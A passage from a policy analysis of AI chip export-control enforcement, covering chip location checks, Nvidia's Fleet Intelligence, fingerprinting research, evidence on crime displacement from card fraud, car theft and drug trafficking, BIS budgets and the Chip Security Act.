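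Inspectors can make a visit without access to the smuggled chips. If chips registered in Johor don't respond, an inspector goes to Johor, and if the chips aren't there, the government can refuse the buyer further supplies and question whoever sold to it. Inspectors also become harder to fool on site, because they can request a signed reply from every machine, which dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could not give.

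Nuclear negotiators faced a similar combination of ambiguous signals and scarce visits. In the early 1960s seismographs couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have needed inspectors. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963, while Washington wanted seven. They did not agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. For chips, the host country shares in that judgment, because American inspectors need Malaysia's cooperation to visit a data center in Johor. BIS also has few inspectors to send.

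Timing checks also miss the stage at which many known smugglers acted. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so the check reveals little until someone installs it. Companies used to have employees follow shipments from the factory and account for every sealed crate, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls expensive and prone to abuse. The trackers that American authorities hid in some shipments cover this gap at lower cost, but only for shipments that already look suspicious. A deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery would be a sensible addition, because chips that are never installed would then also appear on the list.

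### Fleet Intelligence

The first large deployment is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that began as an optional tool for data center operators to monitor the health of their chips. An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On the two newer generations, it also uses cryptography to confirm that each chip is genuine.

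Nvidia made the tool compulsory in steps. In early November 2026 it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. They will have to provide location information for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites itself.

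Who sees the data is less clear. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive the locations of every customer's chips, and TechCrunch wrote that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia. Since the data go to a service that Nvidia hosts, the company presumably runs it on customers' behalf and sees locations only when a customer shares them. An operator can then use the tool to prove to a BIS auditor that its chips are in place, but Nvidia is not necessarily alerted if some go missing.

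TechCrunch concluded that Fleet Intelligence "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A smuggler will not install the program, and Nvidia cannot tell a chip without it from one that a customer never switched on. Getting a list of missing chips requires comparing the chips that report with those that Nvidia and its distributors sold. The disputed figures for Megaspeed show that even Nvidia's sales records may be incomplete.

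The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has disclosed neither a deadline for installing it nor penalties for refusing. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not have covered several of the accused smugglers, who bought through other kinds of company, such as a supposed estate agency in Tampa and a computer dealer near Los Angeles.

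On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Fleet Intelligence was not yet available to all customers at that time. If the Malaysian customer had been required to enroll the servers within, say, a month of delivery, a missed enrollment could have prompted an inquiry early in 2026. Instead, the diversion became known almost a year after the shipment.

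Location checks can help find smuggled chips, since a chip in Shenzhen is in the wrong place whoever uses it. They do nothing about rented servers, because a check would correctly place a chip in Johor while a company in Beijing uses it. Some critics reject location checks altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and that its location does not show which. That is correct, but it has less force as an objection to using the checks to find smuggled chips.

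Chipmakers worry about losing foreign customers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, which Nvidia denies having. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 industry groups told Congress the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act were "burdensome" and called for a technical review first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect honest customers' privacy, but when a chip didn't answer a location check, the first to decide what to do would be a company that profits from selling to that customer.

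### Leads that need no cooperation

Investigators can sometimes find chips without their owners' cooperation. In October 2026 the security firm Lava searched the internet for monitoring software that operators had left open to the public. It found 4,724 Nvidia chips at network addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 Blackwells, 32 of them B300s (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). Lava warned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish a violation.

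Nvidia answered that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than 0.5%. That figure excludes undetected smuggling, and Epoch AI estimates that all smuggling amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Lava's count can't establish the total either, because it depends on how many operators in China were careless.

A finished model also contains traces of the chips used to train it. Before training, software fills a model with pseudo-random starting values, and the pattern depends on how many processing units the chip has (132 in Nvidia's Hopper chips, 148 or 152 in its Blackwells). By reproducing this step, a group called UnemploymentLabs concluded that developers had used Blackwells to train DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and two other Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. The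 method needs a copy of the model, so it works only on published models. The researchers say it can't show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. BIS can use the results to decide which companies to ask about, and rental records might then show whether those companies used lawful servers abroad.

### How much tamper resistance the check needs

An evader who wants to hide a smuggled chip can either extract the secret key that signs the chip's replies and forge them, or let the chip stop replying. The evader will choose whichever costs less.

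Suppose an inspector's visit would cost a buyer $10,000 for each smuggled chip, through lost supplies and legal trouble. Getting the key out costs $2,000 a chip if the protection is weak and $14,000 if it is strong. (All three figures are invented.)

| Chance that silence brings an inspector | Cost of silence per chip | Evader pays if the key is weakly protected | Evader pays if the key is strongly protected |
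|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 90% | $9,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 |

In this example, strong protection adds nothing over weak protection unless inspectors visit more than one time in five when a chip goes silent. Above that rate, weak protection wastes most of the benefit of inspections, because evaders can defeat the protection instead of letting the chip go silent. Evaders therefore take the cheapest route within the location check too, which suggests improving the follow-up on silent chips first and the protection of the key second. Even at a 90% chance of a visit, protection that costs more than $9,000 a chip to defeat is stronger than the check requires.

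IAPS came to a similar view by sorting evaders by how much they mind being caught. An insecure check would probably be enough for companies that have a reputation to protect. Checks on front companies that hide their work would need exceptionally secure software or hardware, and checks on governments that don't care about discovery would need provably secure designs. IAPS still saw some value in using a weak check against such governments, because faking locations takes constant work and people make mistakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a chip with a strong enough flexHEG enclosure would not need a location check, because a government could govern the chip's use remotely wherever the chip was.

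Current chips are at the weaker end of tamper resistance, and a skilled attacker with a laboratory might extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key.

The test program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The number each unit reads shows its place in the order, and the order differs slightly from chip to chip. Before the sale, the manufacturer would run the program with many starting numbers, called seeds, and record the results. Later, a server would send the chip one of these seeds that it had not sent before and compare the answer with the record. Because every seed gives a different pattern, an evader can't replay an old answer.

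Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per chip for each of two seeds. They used eight runs from each chip and seed as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they used the better of two runs, they made no mistakes, although with so few chips the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5%. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 false alarms in every round of checks.

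The timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a message to Shenzhen and back takes perhaps 40 milliseconds longer than one within Johor. An evader who ran the program 1.4% faster could hide that difference. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the scheme is secure only if nobody can speed the program up or simulate the chip, and they expect that establishing this would take several rounds of test attacks. They have not yet shown that a chip's pattern stays the same as the chip ages, changes temperature or travels.

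Recording the patterns would also take time. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds, and running each one eight times would occupy a chip for about an hour and 40 minutes before sale. Recording enough patterns for daily checks would take almost 12 hours. For chips already abroad, an inspector would first have to confirm each chip's identity and location, and could record its patterns during the same visit.

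## Natural experiments in other fields: what offenders do when one route closes

The strict model predicts that closing one route prevents no evasion as long as another is worth its price, because every evader switches. Nobody has measured whether buyers of smuggled chips behave that way. Researchers have studied how card fraudsters, car thieves, drug traffickers and hijackers responded when a government or an industry hardened one target and left others alone.

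Displacement means that offenders switch to another route when one closes. The displacement rate is the number of offenses that appear elsewhere divided by the number that disappear from the hardened target. Under the strict model, the rate is 100%. If it were a third, closing a route that carried 90,000 H100e a year would keep 60,000 of them from evaders. Sometimes crime also declines at targets that nobody hardened, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

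### Payment cards

Chip and PIN became mandatory in Britain in 2005. It cost £1–2 billion to introduce, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. A forger can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe but not its chip, and a thief who steals the card also needs the PIN. Neither safeguard helps when someone types a stolen card number into a website. The table shows the card industry's own figures for losses on British cards.

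| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases (internet, phone, mail) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

The first two years roughly match the strict model's prediction. The trade magazine Electronic Payments International reported that losses on lost and stolen cards also fell, from £114.4 million in 2004 to £68.5 million in 2006. Losses on these and counterfeit cards together fell by £77 million, while remote fraud rose by £62 million, or 80% of that amount. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because online shopping was growing.

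Counterfeiting then rose again, and by 2008 it cost more than it had before the chips, because foreign cash machines and shops still accepted a copied magnetic stripe. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reported that fraud abroad had nearly doubled in two years. The chip therefore protected a British card only as well as the least protected country that accepted the card. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, attributes the fall in counterfeiting since 2008 to chips in Britain and their spread around the world.

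Remote fraud fell when counterfeiting collapsed. PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* reports that remote fraud fell by 31% between 2008 and 2010, and total card losses fell from £610 million to £365 million. Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets* reported that when the decline began in 2009, the industry's association said there was no single reason for it. Banks may have been protecting online payments at the same time, leaving criminals with fewer alternatives. That would fit the theory of complements, but the totals cannot prove it.

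American figures cover a shorter period and show something closer to full displacement. Surveys of card networks by the Federal Reserve (2018) found that chip payments grew from 3% to 27% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. Fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. The overall rate of card fraud was nearly flat. Card-number fraud cost $3.46 billion in 2016 and counterfeiting $2.62 billion. The year before, counterfeiting had been larger, at 44% of card fraud against 39%, according to Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. The magazine attributed the rise in online fraud to data breaches as well as chip cards. The effects of the two causes cannot be separated using two years of data and no comparison group.

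In Britain, remote fraud has since shifted to more and smaller thefts. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million and the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so the annual loss barely changed. UK Finance credits extra checks, such as one-time passcodes, with reducing the loss per case, and says that criminals now trick customers into disclosing the codes. A safeguard that makes large thefts harder may therefore lead to many small ones. The new rule on remote access to chips restricts only large rentals, so evaders may likewise switch to many small ones.

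Criminals also persuade people to send them money directly, and British customers lost £576 million this way in 2025, almost as much as to all card fraud. In some of these scams the victim thinks the money is going to someone else, such as a solicitor, and a check that the account name matches can stop the payment. These scams' share of the losses fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In others the victim trusts the criminal and means to pay them, so the name matches, and losses from those scams rose by 35% in one year. UK Finance doesn't claim that the same criminals moved from one type to the other, and victims of investment scams can take years to come forward, so reported losses may lag the scams.

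### Cars with and without immobilizers

Car theft offers a better test, because researchers could compare cars with and without protection at the same time. An engine immobilizer electronically stops a car from starting without its key, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, so whether a car had one depended on when it was built, not on how worried its owner was about theft.

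van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this to study thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. They compared the theft rates of cars built before and after each model got the device as standard, allowing for the age of the car, the model and the year. Cars with the device were 72% less likely to be stolen. When the researchers also allowed for a change among older cars, they found that theft of cars without the device had risen by 26%. They subtracted one figure from the other to get a net reduction of 46%, and concluded that a little less than a third of the benefit had gone to waste on older cars.

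The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers the net reduction to 40%. The working paper treats the logarithms in its equation as percentages, which overstates large falls. With exact conversion, its 46% fall becomes 37%, and its 26% rise among older cars becomes 30%. That rise could be anything from almost nothing to two thirds.

The number of thefts that moved depends on how many cars of each kind were on the road, which a simple subtraction leaves out. I assume that all cars were equally likely to be stolen beforehand and that the two converted percentages held throughout.

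| Share of cars with the device | Thefts left, out of 100 | Share of averted thefts that moved to older cars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 80% |
| 75% | 80 | 27% |
| 90% | 70 | 9% |

The true rise among older cars probably varied as the fleet changed, so these figures are rough. They agree with a Home Office study that Russell Webster summarizes on his website about drugs and crime. Morgan, Shaw, Feist and Byron compared countries that adopted immobilizers at different speeds. The devices had little effect at first, because thieves turned to older cars, and a pronounced effect once most cars had them.

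The device was worth its cost despite displacement. The published paper estimates that fitting 34 cars with it, at €50 each, averts one theft for €1,700. The working paper collects estimates of the social cost of a car theft, which range from about €5,000 to €12,000. Van Ours and Vollaard also saw no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, as motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

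Professional thieves responded differently from joyriders. On the working paper's scale, theft fell by about 70% for the cheapest two classes of car, by about a third for mid-range cars, and by 16% for executive cars, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Some thieves stole the keys, for instance from showrooms or coats in restaurants, or took the car on a truck. After about ten years, thieves learned to start cars without the original key by reprogramming their electronics.

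Some studies of immobilizers can't show whether thieves switched to other cars. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, found that thefts of American vehicles with immobilizers fell by 80% relative to a matched group without them. Displacement would widen such a gap. If thefts of protected cars fell from 100 to 50 and thefts of the others rose from 100 to 150, protected cars would look 67% safer although total thefts had not changed. But the overall US vehicle theft rate also fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, so displacement can't be the whole explanation.

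### Detours on Mexican roads

A drug trafficker choosing among roads is the closest match to a smuggler choosing among transit countries. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied crackdowns by mayors from the PAN, the conservative party that led Mexico's campaign against traffickers after 2006. Police don't choose where to crack down at random, so Dell compared towns the PAN narrowly won with towns it narrowly lost between 2007 and 2010. These towns were alike on average, and chance largely decided which got a PAN mayor.

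Dell then modeled the road network, with traffickers taking the cheapest path from the places that produce drugs to the US border while avoiding towns with a narrowly elected PAN mayor, so each PAN victory changes the predicted paths elsewhere. When a predicted path moved into a town, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell did not use changes in seizures to draw the paths, so they are independent evidence that traffickers look for the next cheapest route. A richer version of the model makes a road more expensive when several traffickers use it, much as a smuggling ring gets more expensive when too many buyers rely on it.

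Dell's study shows that traffic moved, but not how much. Dell writes that estimating the share would require assumptions about cultivation and seizure rates that might be untenable. The total effect on supply was probably small, since the crackdowns are unlikely to have reduced American drug use much for long. Earlier campaigns against coca had a similar result. Cultivation moved to Colombia after Bolivia and Peru destroyed crops in the 1990s, then moved back when Colombia destroyed crops in the 2000s, leaving the total unchanged.

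Even strong enforcement may raise prices only modestly. Kuziemko and Levitt, cited by Dell, found that a fifteenfold increase in imprisonment for drug offenses in the United States between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by 5–15%. The same percentage increase on a $49,000 smuggled chip would be $2,450 to $7,350, less than the $7,800 assumed earlier for a crackdown that raised seizures from one chip in ten to one in four. Chips are bulkier than cocaine and come from a few known factories, so seizures could matter more, but the cocaine evidence is a reason not to expect too much from arrests alone.

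Dell's method could help with chips. Officials could map the cheapest routes from server factories to China, raise the cost of passing through Malaysia in the model, and see which countries the cheapest routes then cross. Customs records would then show whether shipments to those countries had grown.

### Metal detectors

Airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined how transnational terrorists responded, using quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model predicts each kind from the recent history of all of them, then tests for a shift when a new policy starts. After the metal detectors arrived, skyjackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with barricaded attackers and hostages rose. An earlier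 paper, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), reached the same conclusion about hostage-taking and found that international agreements had no discernible effect.

Another study, *Testing a rational choice model*, looked only at hijackings and measured the time until the next attempt. New attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. A study of one route can easily miss displacement, though, and this one could not detect any assassinations that replaced hijackings.

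Enders and Sandler had no comparison group of countries without metal detectors, and terrorism changed for many other reasons over those 20 years. A systematic review that Public Safety Canada summarized found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may shift terrorists to other attacks.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm. An assassination usually kills fewer people than the destruction of a full airliner, so a policy could save lives without reducing the number of attacks. Similarly, chip enforcement could reduce harm without reducing evasion if a company that loses its smuggler rents servers that an American court can reach. The fall in attacks on diplomats suggests that making one route harder can also reduce the use of another that depends on the same people or weapons. A raid on a front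 company might likewise disrupt both smuggling and the renting of servers under a false name.

### How often displacement appears

Each of those cases could be unusual. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the place or the target instead of the offender, for example by adding locks or lights. The evaluations contained about 570 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down these checks as follows.

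| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement appeared | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the gain. A later review of projects covering larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. On this evidence, the strict model's prediction is wrong for most ordinary crime.

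The percentages show how often some sign of displacement appeared, not how large it was. Two reviewers coded each check by whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the numbers as a general guide. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to a nearby place, and these checks found diffusion of benefits most often. Evaders of chip controls would mostly change their target or their method, and for those changes displacement was more common than diffusion.

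Older reviews leave room for more displacement than their headline figures suggest. Eck found in 1993 that 91% of 33 studies showed little or no displacement, but "little" included any amount smaller than the crime prevented. Hesseling found in 1994 that 40% of 55 studies showed none, which means 60% showed some. Evaluators may also miss displacement, because offenders can move to places without data or to crimes that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud. A Chinese company that moves its training from a data center in Johor to Chinese chips would be just as hard to detect.

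### From car thieves to chip buyers

The police guide lists three things that determine whether offenders switch: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether there is another opportunity nearby. A casual shoplifter won't drive to a distant supermarket when the local one gets better security. A state-backed laboratory that wants 10,000 chips would go to more trouble than that, so motivation pushes displacement well above the average in the reviews. The evidence on car theft is consistent with this, since compulsory immobilizers did least to protect the executive cars that professional thieves wanted.

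A burglar who knows locks may not know how to commit fraud, and this unfamiliarity protects ordinary victims. It protects export controls less because a chip buyer can hire dealers, freight companies and front companies that already know the other route. Some Chinese companies already use several routes at once, which also makes displacement more likely.

The small number of sellers, however, makes it harder for evaders to switch routes. A Dutch thief who met an immobilizer could choose from millions of older cars, but an evader needs a supplier that can deliver thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can. Two cases account for nine tenths of the smuggling in Epoch's list of public allegations. If investigators close one such channel, evaders may be unable to replace it for months. Huawei's output and the supply of overseas servers are limited too, so some evaders can't get the computing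 power they want.

Delaying offenders is also useful. According to the police guide, even highly motivated offenders need time to find new territory or learn new methods. A burglar might lose a month this way. A developer that loses six months while its competitors move to the next generation of chips may never catch up, even if it eventually gets all the computing power it wanted. A displacement figure measured after several years would not capture the effect of this delay.

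Older chips without safeguards correspond to the older cars, but they should lose their importance sooner. Dutch cars lasted 14.5 years on average, while Petrie and Aarne expect a previous generation of chips to remain useful for frontier work for about three or four years after new designs replace it. But an evader can combine old chips, which a thief can't do with old cars. The first years after hardening would probably resemble the first row of the car table, with most of the benefit lost as evaders switch to unprotected chips.

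Thieves could not see from the street whether a car had an immobilizer, although they could guess from its license plate. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that security offenders can't observe may also protect targets that lack it, because any target might have it. A published list of governed chips lets evaders see which chips to avoid, and so encourages displacement. Secret trackers in some shipments don't, because smugglers have to worry that any shipment might contain one.

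Chip safeguards may also fail sooner than immobilizers, which held out for about ten years against thieves without laboratories. A state that found a repeatable way through a chip's safeguards would have no need to switch routes, and the government's spending on those safeguards would be wasted as thoroughly as if the state had switched.

These differences suggest predicting displacement separately for each type of buyer. For a startup or a university laboratory, the displacement of about a third that van Ours and Vollaard found is a sensible starting guess, and hardening a costlier route could still deter some of them. For a state-backed buyer or a large technology company, displacement is likely to be nearly complete wherever another route has room, as in the strict model. Since these large buyers account for most of the computing power that worries governments, the strict model is the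 safer guide for money spent against them, corrected mainly for the capacity of the other routes.

Chips have had one crude natural experiment, the surge in smuggling after the H20 ban of April 2025. Newer chips were arriving at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the surge was displacement. The rule on overseas rentals offers a better experiment because it has a threshold, 12 million TPP, and a deadline for existing operators, 17 February 2027. If large Chinese customers turn to smugglers, resale prices in China should rise around that date, and rise more for Blackwell chips, the kind that INF Tech and ByteDance arranged to use abroad, than for older H100s. If they split their work into smaller rentals instead, rentals just below the threshold should become much more common. Researchers would have to start recording resale prices and rental sizes before the deadline, and a sudden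 delivery of licensed H200s would make the result harder to interpret.

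## Budgets and bills: how spending is divided and how the model would divide it

BIS received $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Most of the increase would pay for investigators. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the enforcement unit would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officers stationed overseas would rise from 25 to 65. (Mondaq gives about $255 million for enforcement, probably because it counts overhead differently.)

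The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists 290 new agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 38 engineers on BIS's licensing side. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* lists another 23 support staff. Without the engineers, these positions total 370, exactly the increase Kessler gave, so the 40 new overseas officers are probably among the 290 agents. The extra $179 million works out to about $484,000 a year for each of the 370 positions, including equipment, travel and overhead.

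For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) much less than it requested. The *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* sought $303 million, including money for 226 more enforcement positions than in fiscal 2024, but the enforcement unit has gained 52. For fiscal 2027, a House bill would provide the full $450 million requested, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $414 million, including $94 million that would not expire at the end of the year.

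Neither bill is law. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a stopgap keeps agencies at roughly their fiscal 2026 budgets until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap that would run to 31 March 2027. If that passes, BIS would go through the first half of fiscal 2027 without its new staff.

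Neither the BIS part of the Senate draft nor the summary of the House bill sets aside money for research on tamper-resistant chips. The House bill would also cut research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology by $119 million. The institute publishes the government's physical-security standard for cryptographic devices. The Pentagon's research agency or the intelligence agencies may be funding such work under broader headings.

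### What the enforcement money buys

BIS says its enforcement agents each handle an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. BIS has a reason to stress its workload because it is asking for money, but the Super Micro case took place under these conditions, and most of the servers had left long before inspectors arrived.

In fiscal 2025 BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Overseas officers made about 88% of the checks. If there were 25 of them that year, each made about 65, at around $7,500 per check. At that rate, 40 more officers could make about 2,600 more checks a year, though the checks cover every controlled product and checking a large data center takes longer than most checks.

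Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Penalties in export cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The fiscal 2024 enforcement budget was $86 million, so penalties were about a fifth of that amount in 2024 and nearly four times that amount in 2025.

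The totals swing this much because they depend on a few large companies. A $95 million penalty on Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for 88% of BIS's civil penalties in fiscal 2025. A $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, probably accounted for nearly all of the $258 million in the first half of fiscal 2026. Established American companies pay their fines, but a shell company in Malaysia may have no assets left to collect. Fine revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much agents raise the cost of smuggling chips.

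GAO found that BIS has had no long-term workforce plan since a 2016 effort that dropped out of its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS works out its staffing needs year by year. At the end of fiscal 2024, 9% of its funded positions were vacant. If the same share of the 370 new positions stayed vacant, about $16 million of the increase would fund empty positions. The Commerce Department agreed to do long-term workforce planning, which should show how many agents work on chips and how many on everything else. Without that figure, Congress can't tell how much of the increase would affect evaders.

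### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concern licensing and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

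Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three in the final defense bill. Congress still has to pass the bill, and it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. An August 2025 draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), sets out more of the detail, though the final wording may differ. It accepts four kinds of mechanism:

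- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- certification by an American company that controls and operates the chips
- a timing check through a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been moved, gone to another user or been tampered with. These duties fall on the companies that design and sell chips for AI data centers, and the draft gives Commerce no extra money to enforce them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, carrying a Reuters report, predicts new compliance costs for Nvidia. BIS would also have more work, since it would have to write the rules and read the reports.

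The August 2025 draft states that nothing in the Act obliges Commerce to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or location hardware. Supporters say that the Act forbids kill switches, but under this draft a chipmaker could still build one, and Commerce might still try to require one under other powers. The Act therefore promotes reporting mechanisms and leaves use limits, such as offline licensing, to later decisions.

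Within two years of enactment, Commerce must also study further safeguards, including ways to prevent tampering. Under the 2025 draft, the study must estimate the cost of tampering with chips or otherwise getting around the safeguards at scale, a figure missing from the engineering assessments. If Commerce found worthwhile improvements, it would have two more years to require them. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce uses all the time allowed, the location rule would arrive in December 2027, the study in December 2028 and any stronger requirement in December 2030. At Petrie and Aarne's pace, older chips would remain useful for frontier work until 2033 or 2034.

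Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are too long. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the March 2026 version accepts "periodic" inspections, which don't have to be random or at short notice. Commerce could choose these over timing checks. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers before an audit, so an announced inventory could satisfy the law and still fail to detect diverted chips. Commerce could fix most of this problem in its rules by requiring a signed reply from every machine during an inventory.

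A smaller bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would have BIS reward people who report export violations and would protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it without objection in May 2026, and the House has not acted on it since, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate's draft budget already lets BIS pay informers. Rewards could raise the cost of several routes, because employees see repacked servers, false customer records and opened chips. They would help least inside China, where informers would face a much greater risk.

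### What each route costs now

The table gives a low and a high cost for each route, per H100e, from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Route | Low | High | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting overseas servers | $19,000 | $35,000 | Hardware prices in two deals; the high figure adds a guess for the operator's profit | Large rentals need a license |
| Buying licensed H200s | $32,000 | $40,000 | Assumed price, without and with the 25% fee | Nvidia has stopped selling them |
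| Smuggling chips without safeguards | $30,000 | $51,500 | University contracts; highest dealer price | Open |
| Buying Chinese-made chips | $45,000 | $65,000 | Guess | Open, supply limited |
| Breaking governed chips lawfully held | $29,000 | $237,500 | Lawful price plus $4,000 to $200,000 for breaking (invented) | Few such chips exist |
| Smuggling governed chips, then breaking them | $34,000 | $251,500 | Smuggled price plus the same invented range | Few such chips exist |

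The ranges overlap, so it is unclear which route is cheapest. The calculations below use the earlier single figures of $35,000 for renting, $49,000 for smuggling, $55,000 for Chinese-made chips and $69,000 for smuggling a governed chip and breaking it.

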